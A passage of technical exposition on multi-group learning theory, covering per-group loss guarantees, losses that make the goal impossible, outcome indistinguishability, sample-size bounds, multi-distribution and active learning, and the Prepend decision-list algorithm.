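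The data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the size of a finite comparison class $H$, so adding any rule that people already use or might propose requires little extra data. If $H$ contains a hospital's current risk score, the guarantee means that no group in $G$ does more than $\varepsilon$ worse under the new predictor than under the old score. Blum and Lykouris imagine that the designer, third parties and the groups themselves all contribute rules. A group then has almost nothing to gain from leaving to use its own rule, because the shared predictor does nearly as well for its members.

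Adding a hypothesis can make the resulting predictor worse for a group, even though the group's target can only improve. Blum and Lykouris give an example for a weighted-voting method in their sequential setting. One group is the whole population and the other is half of it. Rule $a$ has an average loss of 0.2 on everyone. Rule $b$, which applies only to the smaller group, also has a loss of 0.2. Rule $c$ is always wrong on the smaller group and always right on everyone else.

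Without rule $a$, the method learns to use $b$ on the smaller group and $c$ on the rest, and its overall loss is about 0.1. With rule $a$ in the class, the method gives $c$ less weight because of its losses on the smaller group, and uses $a$ at least half the time on people for whom $c$ is perfect. The overall loss rises to at least about 0.15. The guarantee still holds, since the best single rule for the whole population has a loss of 0.2. But a group that expects this has a reason to withhold a rule. Running the method separately in each cell of people who belong to the same groups removes this incentive, but there can be very many cells.

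### How a designer can void the guarantee

Rothblum and Yona warn that a decision-maker who intends to discriminate against a group could manipulate the choice of $G$ or $H$. The decision-maker could delete the features that would allow $G$ to include the group, or leave the group in $G$ but fill $H$ with hypotheses that perform poorly on it.

For example, suppose a hypothesis that uses a blood test errs on 5 percent of kidney patients, and the best hypothesis without the test errs on 25 percent. A designer who excludes every hypothesis that uses the test can release a predictor that errs on 26 percent of kidney patients and truthfully report an excess error of 0.01. If the blood test is also the only record of who has kidney disease, deleting it removes the group from $G$, and the guarantee no longer bounds the error on these patients.

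The same thing can happen without bad intent, when a developer never collected the test results. In either case, neither more training data nor a correct proof that the algorithm works would reveal the problem. Rothblum and Yona conclude that the choices of $G$ and $H$ need separate scrutiny. An auditor would have to ask which features the designer left out and whether a model from outside $H$ does much better on the group.

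### A loss that makes the goal impossible

A loss is decomposable if a group's loss is the average of a score for each member:

$$L(f \mid g) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(x, y, f(x)) \mid x \in g].$$

The score $\ell$ may depend on the person's features, label and prediction, but not on who else is in the group. The error rate, the squared error and losses with fixed penalties, such as 1 for a missed pneumothorax and 0.05 for a false alarm, are all decomposable. The requirements for overlapping groups cannot conflict under any of these losses. The argument is the same as for the error rate, except that the prediction with the lowest expected score replaces the more likely label.

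Some common accuracy measures are not decomposable. For example, the weight of one mistake in the false positive rate depends on how many people in the group have a negative label. Blum and Lykouris show that the multi-group goal can be impossible to achieve when the loss is the average of the false positive and false negative rates.

In their example, groups $A$ and $B$ are equally large and share 20 percent of their members. Everyone who is only in $A$ has a positive label, and everyone who is only in $B$ has a negative one. The label of each shared member is a fair coin toss. Labels are therefore 90 percent positive in $A$ and 90 percent negative in $B$.

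The best rule for $A$ predicts "negative" for the shared members and "positive" for the rest of $A$. It has no false positives and misses 10 of the 90 positives, so its loss is half of 1/9, or 1/18. By symmetry, the best rule for $B$ predicts "positive" for the shared members, and its loss on $B$ is also 1/18.

A single predictor has to treat the shared members in one way. Say it answers "positive" for them with probability $p$ and makes no mistakes on anyone else. Its losses are

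$$\text{on } A:\ \tfrac12\Bigl(p + \tfrac{1-p}{9}\Bigr) = \tfrac{1+8p}{18}, \qquad \text{on } B:\ \tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac{p}{9} + 1 - p\Bigr) = \tfrac{9-8p}{18}.$$

The two losses always add up to 10/18, so at least one of them is 5/18 or more, which is five times the target. More data cannot help, because the shared members' labels are coin tosses and the losses are already calculated over the whole population.

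The conflict arises because the same mistake has a different weight in each group. A false positive on a shared member is one of 10 possible false positives in $A$ but one of 90 in $B$. Under the error rate, it would count as one mistake out of 100 members in both groups. A developer who cares about both kinds of mistake can avoid the conflict by choosing a weight for each kind in advance and using the same weights in every group.

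### Which losses always allow a multi-group predictor

Decomposability is sufficient but not necessary. Calibration error depends on all the people who receive the same score, so it is not decomposable, yet the true outcome probabilities are calibrated on every group at once. Rothblum and Yona therefore looked for a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. They call a loss compatible if, for every population, every $G$, every $H$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some predictor meets the multi-group guarantee.

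Rothblum and Yona's answer applies to unambiguous losses. A loss is unambiguous if, in a population where everyone has the same features $x$, exactly one prediction minimizes it. For squared error, that prediction is the probability of a positive label. In a general population, let $p^*(x)$ be the probability of a positive label among people with features $x$. They prove that an unambiguous loss is compatible exactly when there is a fixed function $t$ such that, in every population, predicting $t(x, p^*(x))$ for each person minimizes the loss. The best prediction for a person then depends only on that person's features and label distribution.

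One direction of the proof is immediate. Restricting the population to a group does not change anyone's $p^*(x)$, so the rule $t(x, p^*(x))$ is optimal on every group.

For the other direction, take a compatible, unambiguous loss and let $t$ give the unique best prediction for each type of person considered alone. Suppose that in some population another predictor $f'$ has a lower loss than this person-by-person rule. Let $G$ contain each type of person as its own group, plus the whole population, and let $H$ contain the rule and $f'$. The single-type groups force the predictor to follow the rule for everyone, but the whole-population group requires a loss as low as that of $f'$, which the rule does not achieve. No predictor can do both once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, which contradicts compatibility.

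In Blum and Lykouris's example, the best prediction does depend on the rest of the group. To minimize the average of the two error rates, a rule should answer "positive" when $p^*(x)$ exceeds the group's share of positive labels. That share is 0.9 in $A$ and 0.1 in $B$, while shared members have a probability of 0.5. (Rothblum and Yona list this average among the unambiguous losses. With equal weights, however, every prediction for a single type of person with uncertain labels gives an average of 1/2, so the direct counterexample is the safer argument.)

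Rothblum and Yona also give an example of an incompatible loss that combines the error rate with a penalty for treating similar people differently. In the example, a person who belongs to two groups has a positive label but resembles the many members of the first group who have negative labels. If the penalty is large, the best rule for the first group predicts "negative" for all of them, including the shared member. Nobody in the second group resembles the shared member, so only accuracy matters there and the best prediction is "positive". A shortage of data is not the obstacle here, because this loss is easy to estimate from a sample, unlike false positive rates, which are hard to estimate when negatives are very rare.

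### Learning through outcome indistinguishability

Because $p^*(x)$ is unknown, Rothblum and Yona's algorithm searches for probabilities that pass a suitable set of tests. It relies on outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork, Kim and colleagues defined in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). Predicted probabilities $p(x)$ can be used to simulate outcomes by drawing, for each person, a 1 with probability $p(x)$ and a 0 otherwise. A test takes cases with either real or simulated outcomes and accepts or rejects them. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a family of tests if, for every test, the probabilities of accepting real and simulated cases differ by at most $\tau$.

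Dwork, Kim and colleagues compare a test to a medical board that reads patient files with either real or simulated five-year survival outcomes. In the weakest version, the board sees only the files and outcomes, and the criterion is closely related to multiaccuracy. In the next, the board also sees each patient's predicted probability, and the criterion corresponds to multicalibration. Stricter versions let the board query the predictor about other patients or read its code.

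Rothblum and Yona use the second version, with tests that look at $k$ cases at a time. For a compatible, unambiguous loss with its function $t$, the algorithm has three steps:

1. For every group $g$ and hypothesis $h$, construct a test that keeps the cases in $g$ and computes the average loss of $t(x, p(x))$ and of $h$ on them. The test accepts if the first is less than the second plus $\varepsilon/2$.
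2. Learn probabilities $p$ that are outcome indistinguishable for all $|G| \cdot |H|$ tests.
3. Output the predictor $t(x, p(x))$. For the error rate, this means rounding $p(x)$ at 1/2.

For the simulated outcomes, $p(x)$ is the true probability by construction, so $t(x, p(x))$ is optimal on every group. Each test therefore almost always accepts the simulated outcomes if $k$ is large enough for the sample averages to be accurate. Outcome indistinguishability implies that each test accepts the real outcomes almost as often. That can happen only if the real loss of $t(x, p(x))$ on $g$ is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of $h$.

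For the second step, Dwork, Kim and colleagues use an algorithm that starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone. Whenever a test distinguishes real outcomes from simulated ones, the algorithm shifts the predictions to reduce the difference. For tests on single cases, each shift brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities by an amount of order $\tau^2$, so the algorithm stops after about $1/\tau^2$ shifts.

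The data requirement grows only with logarithms of $|G|$ and $|H|$, but it is steep in the other parameters. As Tosh and Hsu report it, the number of examples is of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{8}\,\delta^{4}\,\gamma},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this by 256. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $1/\varepsilon^8$ alone is 100 million, whereas the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ in ordinary learning is 100.

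The exponent comes from the fourth power of the sample size for ordinary agnostic learning, which is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. Rothblum and Yona's paper gives only the first power, and Tosh and Hsu cite a personal communication from Rothblum and Yona for the fourth. A result by Dwork, Kim and colleagues helps explain the fourth power. To handle a test on $k$ cases with tolerance $\tau$, their method requires a tolerance of $\tau/k$ for tests on single cases. The resources needed for learning grow with the fourth power of one over the tolerance, and here $k$ must be at least as large as an ordinary training sample.

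For decomposable losses, *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) avoids tests on many cases at once by using tests that compare expected losses directly. Suppose the loss of the predictor's decisions differs by at most $\varepsilon_1$ between real and simulated outcomes, and the loss of every hypothesis differs by at most $\varepsilon_2$. The decisions are optimal for the simulated outcomes, so their real loss is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ above that of any hypothesis. Applying the tests within each group extends this to the multi-group guarantee. Rothblum and Yona's more demanding reduction remains useful for losses such as calibration error, which do not average over individuals.

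## How much data is needed and why the number of groups matters

The amount of data the best methods need grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, and a short calculation about estimating error rates explains why. The size of the smallest group usually matters far more, because a random sample contains few members of a small group.

### From one estimate to all of them

Take one group $g$ and one hypothesis $h$, and suppose the sample contains $m$ members of $g$. They are independent random members of the group, so the mistakes of $h$ on them behave like $m$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $L(h \mid g)$. Write $L_m(h \mid g)$ for the fraction of mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value. Here it gives

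$$\Pr\bigl[\,|L_m(h \mid g) - L(h \mid g)| > t\,\bigr] \le 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

For $t = 0.05$, the right side drops below 0.05 at 738 group members.

A learner compares many hypotheses on many groups, and all of its estimates have to be accurate at once. The union bound handles this: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are $|G| \cdot |H|$ pairs of a group and a hypothesis. If the sample has at least $m$ members of every group, the chance that any estimate is off by more than $t$ is therefore at most

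$$2\,|G|\,|H|\,e^{-2mt^2}.$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{\ln(2\,|G|\,|H|/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

The table shows the result for 1,000 hypotheses, 95 percent confidence and estimates within 0.05.

| Number of groups | Members needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,120 |
| 1,000 | 3,501 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,883 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of groups requires only about 461 more members, because the failure probability of a single estimate falls exponentially with $m$. The extra members make each failure ten times less likely, which offsets having ten times as many estimates.

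The union bound does not require the estimates to be independent, so the groups may overlap in any way. If many groups are nearly identical, their estimates tend to fail together, and the formula gives a larger sample size than necessary. The bound does require $G$ to be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. Otherwise someone could define a group as the sampled patients whom $h$ misclassifies, and $h$ would have a 100 percent error rate on that group in the sample, however good $h$ is.

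### Why accurate estimates do not supply a predictor

With error estimates within 0.05 of the true values, a learner can choose for each group a hypothesis whose error is at most 0.1 above the lowest on that group. It still has to decide what to predict for people in several groups, and the group errors may not be enough to decide this.

The three-region example, where group 1 consists of A and B and group 2 of B and C, shows why. Compare the original population with a second one:

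| Share of positive labels | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Second population | 5/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The two populations have the same group masses, and each of the two hypotheses, "always positive" and "always negative", has the same group errors in both. But in the first population the predictor has to answer "positive" on region B to meet group 1's target. In the second it has to answer "negative" there, because answering "positive" would make it wrong on two thirds of B and at least one third of C. Group 2's error would then be at least 1/2, which is 1/6 above its target.

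Knowing every group error and group mass exactly is therefore not enough to decide what to predict on B. Tosh and Hsu prove a similar result for rules that chain together statements of the form "if in this group, use this hypothesis". They construct two populations with identical group masses and group errors, where every rule of this form misses some target by at least 1/8 in one of the two populations.

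The learner can get the missing information from the training sample by counting mistakes in the overlap. It could then search directly among the combined rules, but it would need accurate estimates for every combined rule, not only for the members of $H$. For 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 groups, the logarithm of Tosh and Hsu's bound on the number of combined rules is about 13,800. The formula above then gives a sample size of about 2.8 million members of each group instead of 3,501.

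That cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups, so the logarithmic rate is a real achievement of the algorithm and does not follow from the union bound alone. Tosh and Hsu reach it by weighted voting among hypotheses. If every group has mass at least $\gamma$, a total sample of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|G|\,|H|}{\delta}$$

is enough for their randomized predictor to meet the multi-group guarantee. Apart from constants, this is what it takes merely to estimate all the group errors to within $\varepsilon$.

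### The cost of small groups

The factor $1/\gamma$ appears because $m$ is the number of group members in the sample, not the size of the whole sample. A random sample of $n$ people contains about $n \Pr[x \in g]$ members of $g$. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population, a sample must have about 488,000 people to contain 4,883 of its members on average, and the actual count may be lower. By a standard bound on such counts, a sample of about 531,000 people is enough for 95 percent confidence that each of a million groups of at least this mass has at least 4,883 members in the sample. For a group with a mass of 0.1 percent, reaching 4,883 members on average takes about 4.9 million people.

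The masses of $k$ disjoint groups add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most $1/k$, and the total sample must be at least about $k$ times the number needed in each group. One group that covers the whole population needs 2,120 people, while a thousand disjoint groups of equal size need about 3.5 million. This is a 1,650-fold increase, to which the smaller mass contributes a factor of 1,000 and the logarithm a factor of only 1.65.

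Overlapping groups can be numerous without being small. For example, intersections of at most two of ten yes-or-no attributes form 201 groups. If each attribute splits the population in half, independently of the others, the smallest groups each contain a quarter of the population. Estimating the error of each of 1,000 hypotheses on every group to within 0.05 then takes 3,180 members per group, or about 12,700 people in total. With 201 disjoint groups of equal size, the total would be about 639,000 people.

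Any method needs more data as the number of disjoint groups grows, because the labels in one clinic may follow a completely different pattern from those in another. Data from the first clinic then don't help with predictions at the second, so each clinic needs enough patients of its own. Splitting every group in half therefore roughly doubles the amount of data needed, but adding another group that covers a quarter of the population requires almost no more.

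### Infinite families

The number of groups is not a useful measure when it is infinite, as with "patients aged between $s$ and $t$" for all numbers $s$ and $t$. But in a finite sample, many of these groups contain exactly the same patients. In a sample of 10,000 patients of different ages, the age ranges produce only 50,005,001 different subsets (natural logarithm 17.7), so for estimation the infinite family behaves much like a finite one with 50 million groups.

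The union bound cannot be applied directly to the subsets in the sample, because these depend on the data. The standard proof therefore introduces a hypothetical second sample of the same size and compares the error rates on the two. The union bound then only has to cover the patterns that the groups and hypotheses can produce on the $2n$ points of both samples. If the VC dimension is $d$, the number of patterns on $n$ points grows no faster than a constant times $n^d$, so its logarithm is at most of order $d \ln n$.

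Tosh and Hsu use this to bound the estimates for all groups and hypotheses at once. Let $n_g$ be the number of sample members in group $g$, and let $\Pi_G(2n)$ and $\Pi_H(2n)$ be the largest numbers of patterns that groups and hypotheses can produce on $2n$ points. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate satisfies

$$|L_n(h \mid g) - L(h \mid g)| \le 9\sqrt{\frac{D}{n_g}}, \qquad D = 2\ln\bigl(\Pi_H(2n)\,\Pi_G(2n)\bigr) + \ln\frac{8}{\delta},$$

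where $L_n(h \mid g)$ is the error rate among the $n_g$ sampled members. If both VC dimensions are at most $d$, the bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

This property is called uniform convergence over groups. A second version of the bound is tighter when a hypothesis makes few mistakes, and it leads to the faster $1/\varepsilon$ rate for groups that have a perfect hypothesis.

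The proof has to handle small groups with some care. A group error is a ratio: the probability that a person is in $g$ and $h$ is wrong, divided by the probability that a person is in $g$. Estimating each probability to within about $\sqrt{D/n}$ and then dividing by the group's mass would give an error of $\sqrt{D/n}\,/\Pr[x \in g]$. Tosh and Hsu instead use the fact that rare events have smaller absolute fluctuations. Both probabilities are accurate to within about $\sqrt{\Pr[x \in g]\,D/n}$, so after the division the error is

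$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{n \Pr[x \in g]}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{D}{n_g}}.$$

For a group with mass 1 percent, this bound is a tenth of the cruder one, so a hundredth of the data gives the same accuracy.

The general theorem's constants are too large for planning a study. With 1,000 hypotheses, 1,000 groups, 95 percent confidence and estimates within 0.05, the theorem requires about a million members of each group, while the direct calculation for finite classes requires 3,501. The theorem is still useful for showing how the required number scales with the VC dimensions.

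### A lower bound from ordinary learning

A learner does not necessarily have to estimate every group error, so these calculations leave open whether a cleverer method could do with less data. Okoroafor proves that in general it cannot. The result concerns mass-weighted excess error. Let $d_G$ and $d_H$ be the VC dimensions of the groups and the hypotheses. Any learner that keeps the mass-weighted excess error of every group below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ needs at least

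$$c\;\frac{d_G + d_H + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, where $c$ is a fixed constant. This holds even with unlimited computing power and even if the predictor may randomize.

The theorem assumes that the loss is the error rate, that $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.001 and $\delta$ at most 1/16, and that both VC dimensions are at least 1. It also assumes that $G$ contains the whole population and the complement of each of its groups, and that $H$ contains a hypothesis and its opposite, such as "always positive" and "always negative".

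The proof uses an existing lower bound for ordinary agnostic learning. Since the whole population is one of the groups, a multi-group learner outputs a predictor whose overall error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best hypothesis in $H$. The learner is therefore also an agnostic learner for $H$, so it needs order $d_H/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

The term $d_G$ comes from a different class of rules. Let $h$ be a hypothesis whose opposite $-h$ is also in $H$. For each group $g$, let $c_g$ be the rule that follows $h$ inside $g$ and $-h$ outside it. These rules can label points in as many ways as the groups can select them, so their VC dimension is $d_G$. Write $\bar g$ for the complement of $g$. The overall error of the multi-group predictor $f$ exceeds that of $c_g$ by

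$$\Pr[x \in g]\bigl(L(f \mid g) - L(h \mid g)\bigr) + \Pr[x \in \bar g]\bigl(L(f \mid \bar g) - L(-h \mid \bar g)\bigr) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

The predictor is thus within $2\varepsilon$ of the best of these rules, and learning them takes order $d_G/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

For instance, suppose the population is divided into ten clinics of equal size, and $G$ contains every union of clinics. There are 1,024 unions, counting the empty one, and their VC dimension is 10, the base-2 logarithm of 1,024. Let $H$ contain "always positive" and "always negative". The clinics where most patients have a positive label form one group, and the remaining clinics form another. A good multi-group predictor must therefore give most clinics their majority label, unless the labels there are almost evenly split. The learner has to find each clinic's majority label separately, because the ten labels are unrelated.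 If the share of positive labels in each clinic differs from one half by a small amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, finding out whether it is above or below one half takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ patients per clinic.

The number of groups matters in this example because a richer family of groups allows more independent facts about which hypothesis is best for which group. If $H$ contains only one hypothesis, there are no such facts to learn, and Okoroafor notes that predicting with that hypothesis gives zero excess error on every group without any data, however many groups there are. Estimating its error on each group would still take data, and more groups would take more data.

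The constant $c$ in the proof is 1 divided by 12,582,912. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $d_G + d_H + \ln(1/\delta) = 100$, the bound requires only 8 examples, which is too few to be useful to a developer. The theorem does establish how the requirement grows. Okoroafor also gives an algorithm whose requirement grows at the same rate up to logarithmic factors, so the growth rate for mass-weighted excess error is known up to those factors.

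### Converting between the two kinds of excess error

To turn a mass-weighted guarantee into a bound of $\varepsilon$ on the ordinary excess error of every group with mass at least $\gamma$, a developer has to run the algorithm with accuracy $\gamma\varepsilon$. By this route, Okoroafor obtains a sample size of order

$$\frac{d_G + d_H + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on $\gamma$ is worse than in Tosh and Hsu's bound for finite classes, which contains $1/\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the factor $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ is 4 million and $1/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ is 40,000.

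The first factor of $1/\gamma$ is unavoidable, since even ordinary learning on a single group of mass $\gamma$ needs enough examples from that group, and they make up only about a fraction $\gamma$ of the sample. The second factor arises because a uniform mass-weighted bound does not account for the smaller fluctuations in rare groups. Tosh and Hsu's bound accounts for them, since it shrinks as the number of examples in each group grows. The table compares the two kinds of bound when both give 0.01 for the whole population.

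| Group mass | Bound that adapts to group size | Uniform mass-weighted bound, converted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Conversely, suppose the excess error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every group with mass at least $\gamma$. Then the mass-weighted excess error is at most $\varepsilon$ on those groups, and it is at most $\gamma$ on smaller groups because no error rate exceeds 1.

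This also explains why disjoint groups seem to need so much less data in the mass-weighted version. Okoroafor shows that if each person belongs to at most $k$ groups, and the learner can list them, on the order of $(d_H + \ln(k/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. For disjoint groups $k$ is 1, so this bound doesn't depend on the number of groups. But with a thousand disjoint groups of mass 0.001 each and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, every predictor meets the guarantee, including one that is always wrong. A developer who cares about each of those groups needs the plain version, which requires more data.

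### Sampling from each group on purpose

A developer who can recruit people from chosen groups avoids the factor $1/\gamma$. Instead of screening 488,000 people, a hospital network could request 4,883 records from the 1 percent group. Multi-distribution learning is the theory of this situation. The learner has $k$ data sources and decides before each draw which one to sample. The sources may be groups, hospitals or devices with different data.

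The usual goal is a low worst-source error. Write $L_i(f)$ for the error of $f$ on source $i$. The requirement is

$$\max_i L_i(f) \le \min_{h \in H} \max_i L_i(h) + \varepsilon.$$

As in group DRO, a single hypothesis sets one target for all sources, whereas the multi-group guarantee gives every group its own.

Learning each of the $k$ sources separately takes order $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples in total, where $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$. Researchers hoped to replace the product $dk$ with the sum $d + k$. In 2022, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao achieved the analogous rate for finite classes, with $\ln|H|$ in place of $d$, and proved that VC classes need at least order $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) asked in *Open Problem* whether that many are also enough. Two papers answered yes almost simultaneously. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and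 colleagues, 2023) proved it up to logarithmic factors, and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) proved it up to a slightly larger factor.

The last column of the table evaluates each formula for $d = k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, without constants or logarithms.

| Method | Order of the total sample | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Learning each source separately | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 4,000,000 |
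| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2 + dk/\varepsilon$ | 280,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | $d/\varepsilon^4 + k/\varepsilon^2$ | 16,040,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 80,000 |

These methods treat learning as a repeated game. In each round, a learner picks a hypothesis with low error on a weighted mixture of the sources, and an adversary then raises the weights of the sources on which that hypothesis had high error. After enough rounds, a predictor that picks one of the hypotheses at random has a worst-source error close to the target. $d$ and $k$ add instead of multiplying because only finding a good hypothesis for the mixture needs an amount of data that depends on $d$. Measuring its error on one more source means estimating a single number.

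The difficulty is that a direct version of the game takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds with about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ new examples in each, for a total of order $(d+k)/\varepsilon^4$. Zhang and colleagues reuse examples from one round to the next. Peng reduces the number of rounds by first running a cruder version of the same algorithm, which confines the losses of the sources to a narrow range. This lowers the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ from 4 to 3. Using this improved algorithm for the first run lowers the exponent to 8/3, and further repetitions bring it arbitrarily close to 2.

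The low rate depends on the learner being free to choose where to sample next and to return something other than one fixed member of $H$. Awasthi and colleagues point out that a dataset collected in advance needs order $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples, because nobody knows beforehand which sources will be difficult. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a learner that must return one fixed member of $H$ also needs order $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples in the worst case. The efficient methods instead return a randomized predictor or a majority vote.

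### What a separate target for each source costs

The additive rate does not hold when every source has its own target. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, cite a result for $k$ sources that have $m$ different, nearly perfect classifiers between them. Learning then takes on the order of $(md + k)/\varepsilon$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. If each source needs its own classifier, $m$ equals $k$, and this is about as many samples as learning each source separately would take. This applies to disjoint groups with unrelated labels. Choosing whom to sample saves the developer from searching for members of rare groups, but every group still needs enough data for its own learning problem.

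Hanashiro and colleagues find that sharing data can fail to help even when a single classifier is the best one for every source. They let the learner output a different predictor for each source and assume that labels are noisy, but not extremely so. In their basic lower bound, the best classifier is wrong a quarter of the time on every input. Learning one such source takes order $d/\varepsilon$ examples. Learning $k$ of them takes at least order

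$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + k\,\min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

The second term comes from checking the classifier on each source. A classifier that works on the mixture may still be slightly wrong on one source, and telling an error rate of 25 percent from one of $25 + 100\varepsilon$ percent takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples from that source. Learning the source from scratch takes about $d/\varepsilon$. With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, checking takes about 1,000,000 examples per source and learning from scratch takes about 100,000, so pooling saves no examples.

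When the noise varies and the lowest achievable error on each source is unknown, coming close to that error on every source takes a further $k\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$ examples. This is the largest of the per-source terms once $d$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 10{,}000$, it raises the per-source requirement from the order of 100 examples to the order of 1,000. Meeting a separate target for each source therefore takes more examples than meeting a common one, even though the same classifier is best on every source.

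### Paying only for informative labels

Sometimes cases are plentiful and labels are expensive, as when an expert has to read each scan. In active learning, the learner sees unlabeled cases and chooses which ones to have labeled. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023) study this for several groups in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, again with the goal of low worst-group error.

The usual strategy for a single population keeps a list of hypotheses that might still be the best. It requests labels only for cases on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, since the other cases cannot change their ranking. With several groups, they can. Rittler and Chaudhuri give an example with two hypotheses that disagree on half of each group:

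| | Group 1, cases in dispute | Group 2, cases in dispute | Group 1, all cases | Group 2, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of $h$ | 25% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Error of $h'$ | 34% | 0% | 17% | 25% |

On the disputed cases, $h$ has the lower worst-group error, 33.3 percent against 34 percent for $h'$. But both hypotheses are right about all the other members of group 1 and wrong about half of the other members of group 2. Over all cases, the worst-group error is 41.7 percent for $h$ and 25 percent for $h'$, so the usual strategy would wrongly choose $h$.

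Their remedy is to label some undisputed cases too. All remaining hypotheses make the same predictions on these cases, so the learner has to estimate only one error rate per group, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels regardless of $d$.

How much active learning saves depends on the disagreement coefficient $\theta$. If the hypotheses that differ from the best one on at most a fraction $r$ of cases disagree among themselves on at most a fraction $\theta r$, for all relevant $r$, then a small $\theta$ means that the disputed region shrinks quickly. It also depends on $\nu$, the lowest worst-group error of any hypothesis. Rittler and Chaudhuri's general method needs order

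$$k\,d\,\theta^2\Bigl(\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2} + 1\Bigr) + \frac{k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labels, up to logarithmic factors. They compare this with the $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ rate for learners that cannot choose individual cases, and find an advantage when $\nu$ and $\theta$ are small and there are not too many groups. The comparison is too favorable, though, because a small $\nu$ helps ordinary learners as well. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, later proved that these need only order $(d+k)(\nu+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

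Zhang and Zhou also replaced the product $kd$ in the active bounds with $k + d$. The difference is large when one hypothesis is nearly perfect on all groups, with $\nu$ at most $\varepsilon/100$. The table uses $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$, $\theta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and omits constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Method | Order of the number of labels | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling every sampled case | $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ | 101,000 |
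| Rittler and Chaudhuri | $k\,d\,\theta \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | 92,000 |
| Zhang and Zhou | $(d+k)\,\theta \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | 9,300 |

Active learning saves fewer labels when the labels are noisier, because the learner must still measure the error on each group. Zhang and Zhou prove that any active learner that must return a member of $H$ needs at least order $k\nu/\varepsilon^2$ labels. If the best hypothesis has a worst-group error $\nu$ of 10 percent and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, this is on the order of 1,000 labels per group, however the learner chooses which examples to label.

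## Correcting a predictor one group at a time

The simplest known procedure for multi-group learning, which Tosh and Hsu call Prepend, starts with an ordinary predictor and repairs it for one group at a time. The learner looks for a group on which some hypothesis clearly beats the current predictor, uses that hypothesis for the group, and repeats until no such group remains. The result is a list of rules that a person can read, but the published proof requires many more examples than weighted voting, which achieves the best rate.

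### The algorithm

Prepend builds a decision list. Such a list has the form "if the person is in group $g_T$, use hypothesis $h_T$; otherwise, if the person is in group $g_{T-1}$, use $h_{T-1}$", and so on, with a default hypothesis $h_0$ for anyone whom no line covers. As before, $L_n(f \mid g)$ is the error rate of $f$ on the group's training examples. The learner sets a tolerance $\varepsilon_n(g)$ for each group and then proceeds as follows:

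1. Run ERM on all the training data. The list $f$ at first contains only the resulting hypothesis, $h_0$.
2. For every group $g$ and hypothesis $h$, compute $L_n(f \mid g) - L_n(h \mid g) - \varepsilon_n(g)$, and take the pair with the largest value.
3. If this value is at least zero, put the pair at the front of the list and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and output the list.

(The first version of the paper has population errors in step 2, which a learner cannot compute. The revised version has training errors.)

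A new line at the front of the list overrides all older lines for members of its group and leaves predictions for everyone else unchanged. When the search stops, no hypothesis beats the list by the tolerance on any group, so the list meets the multi-group guarantee on the training data.

The hypothesis with the lowest training error on a group does not depend on the current list, so a developer can run ERM once on each group's examples and store the results. Each round then only has to measure the current list's error on every group. The search determines which groups need their own line in the list and the order of those lines.

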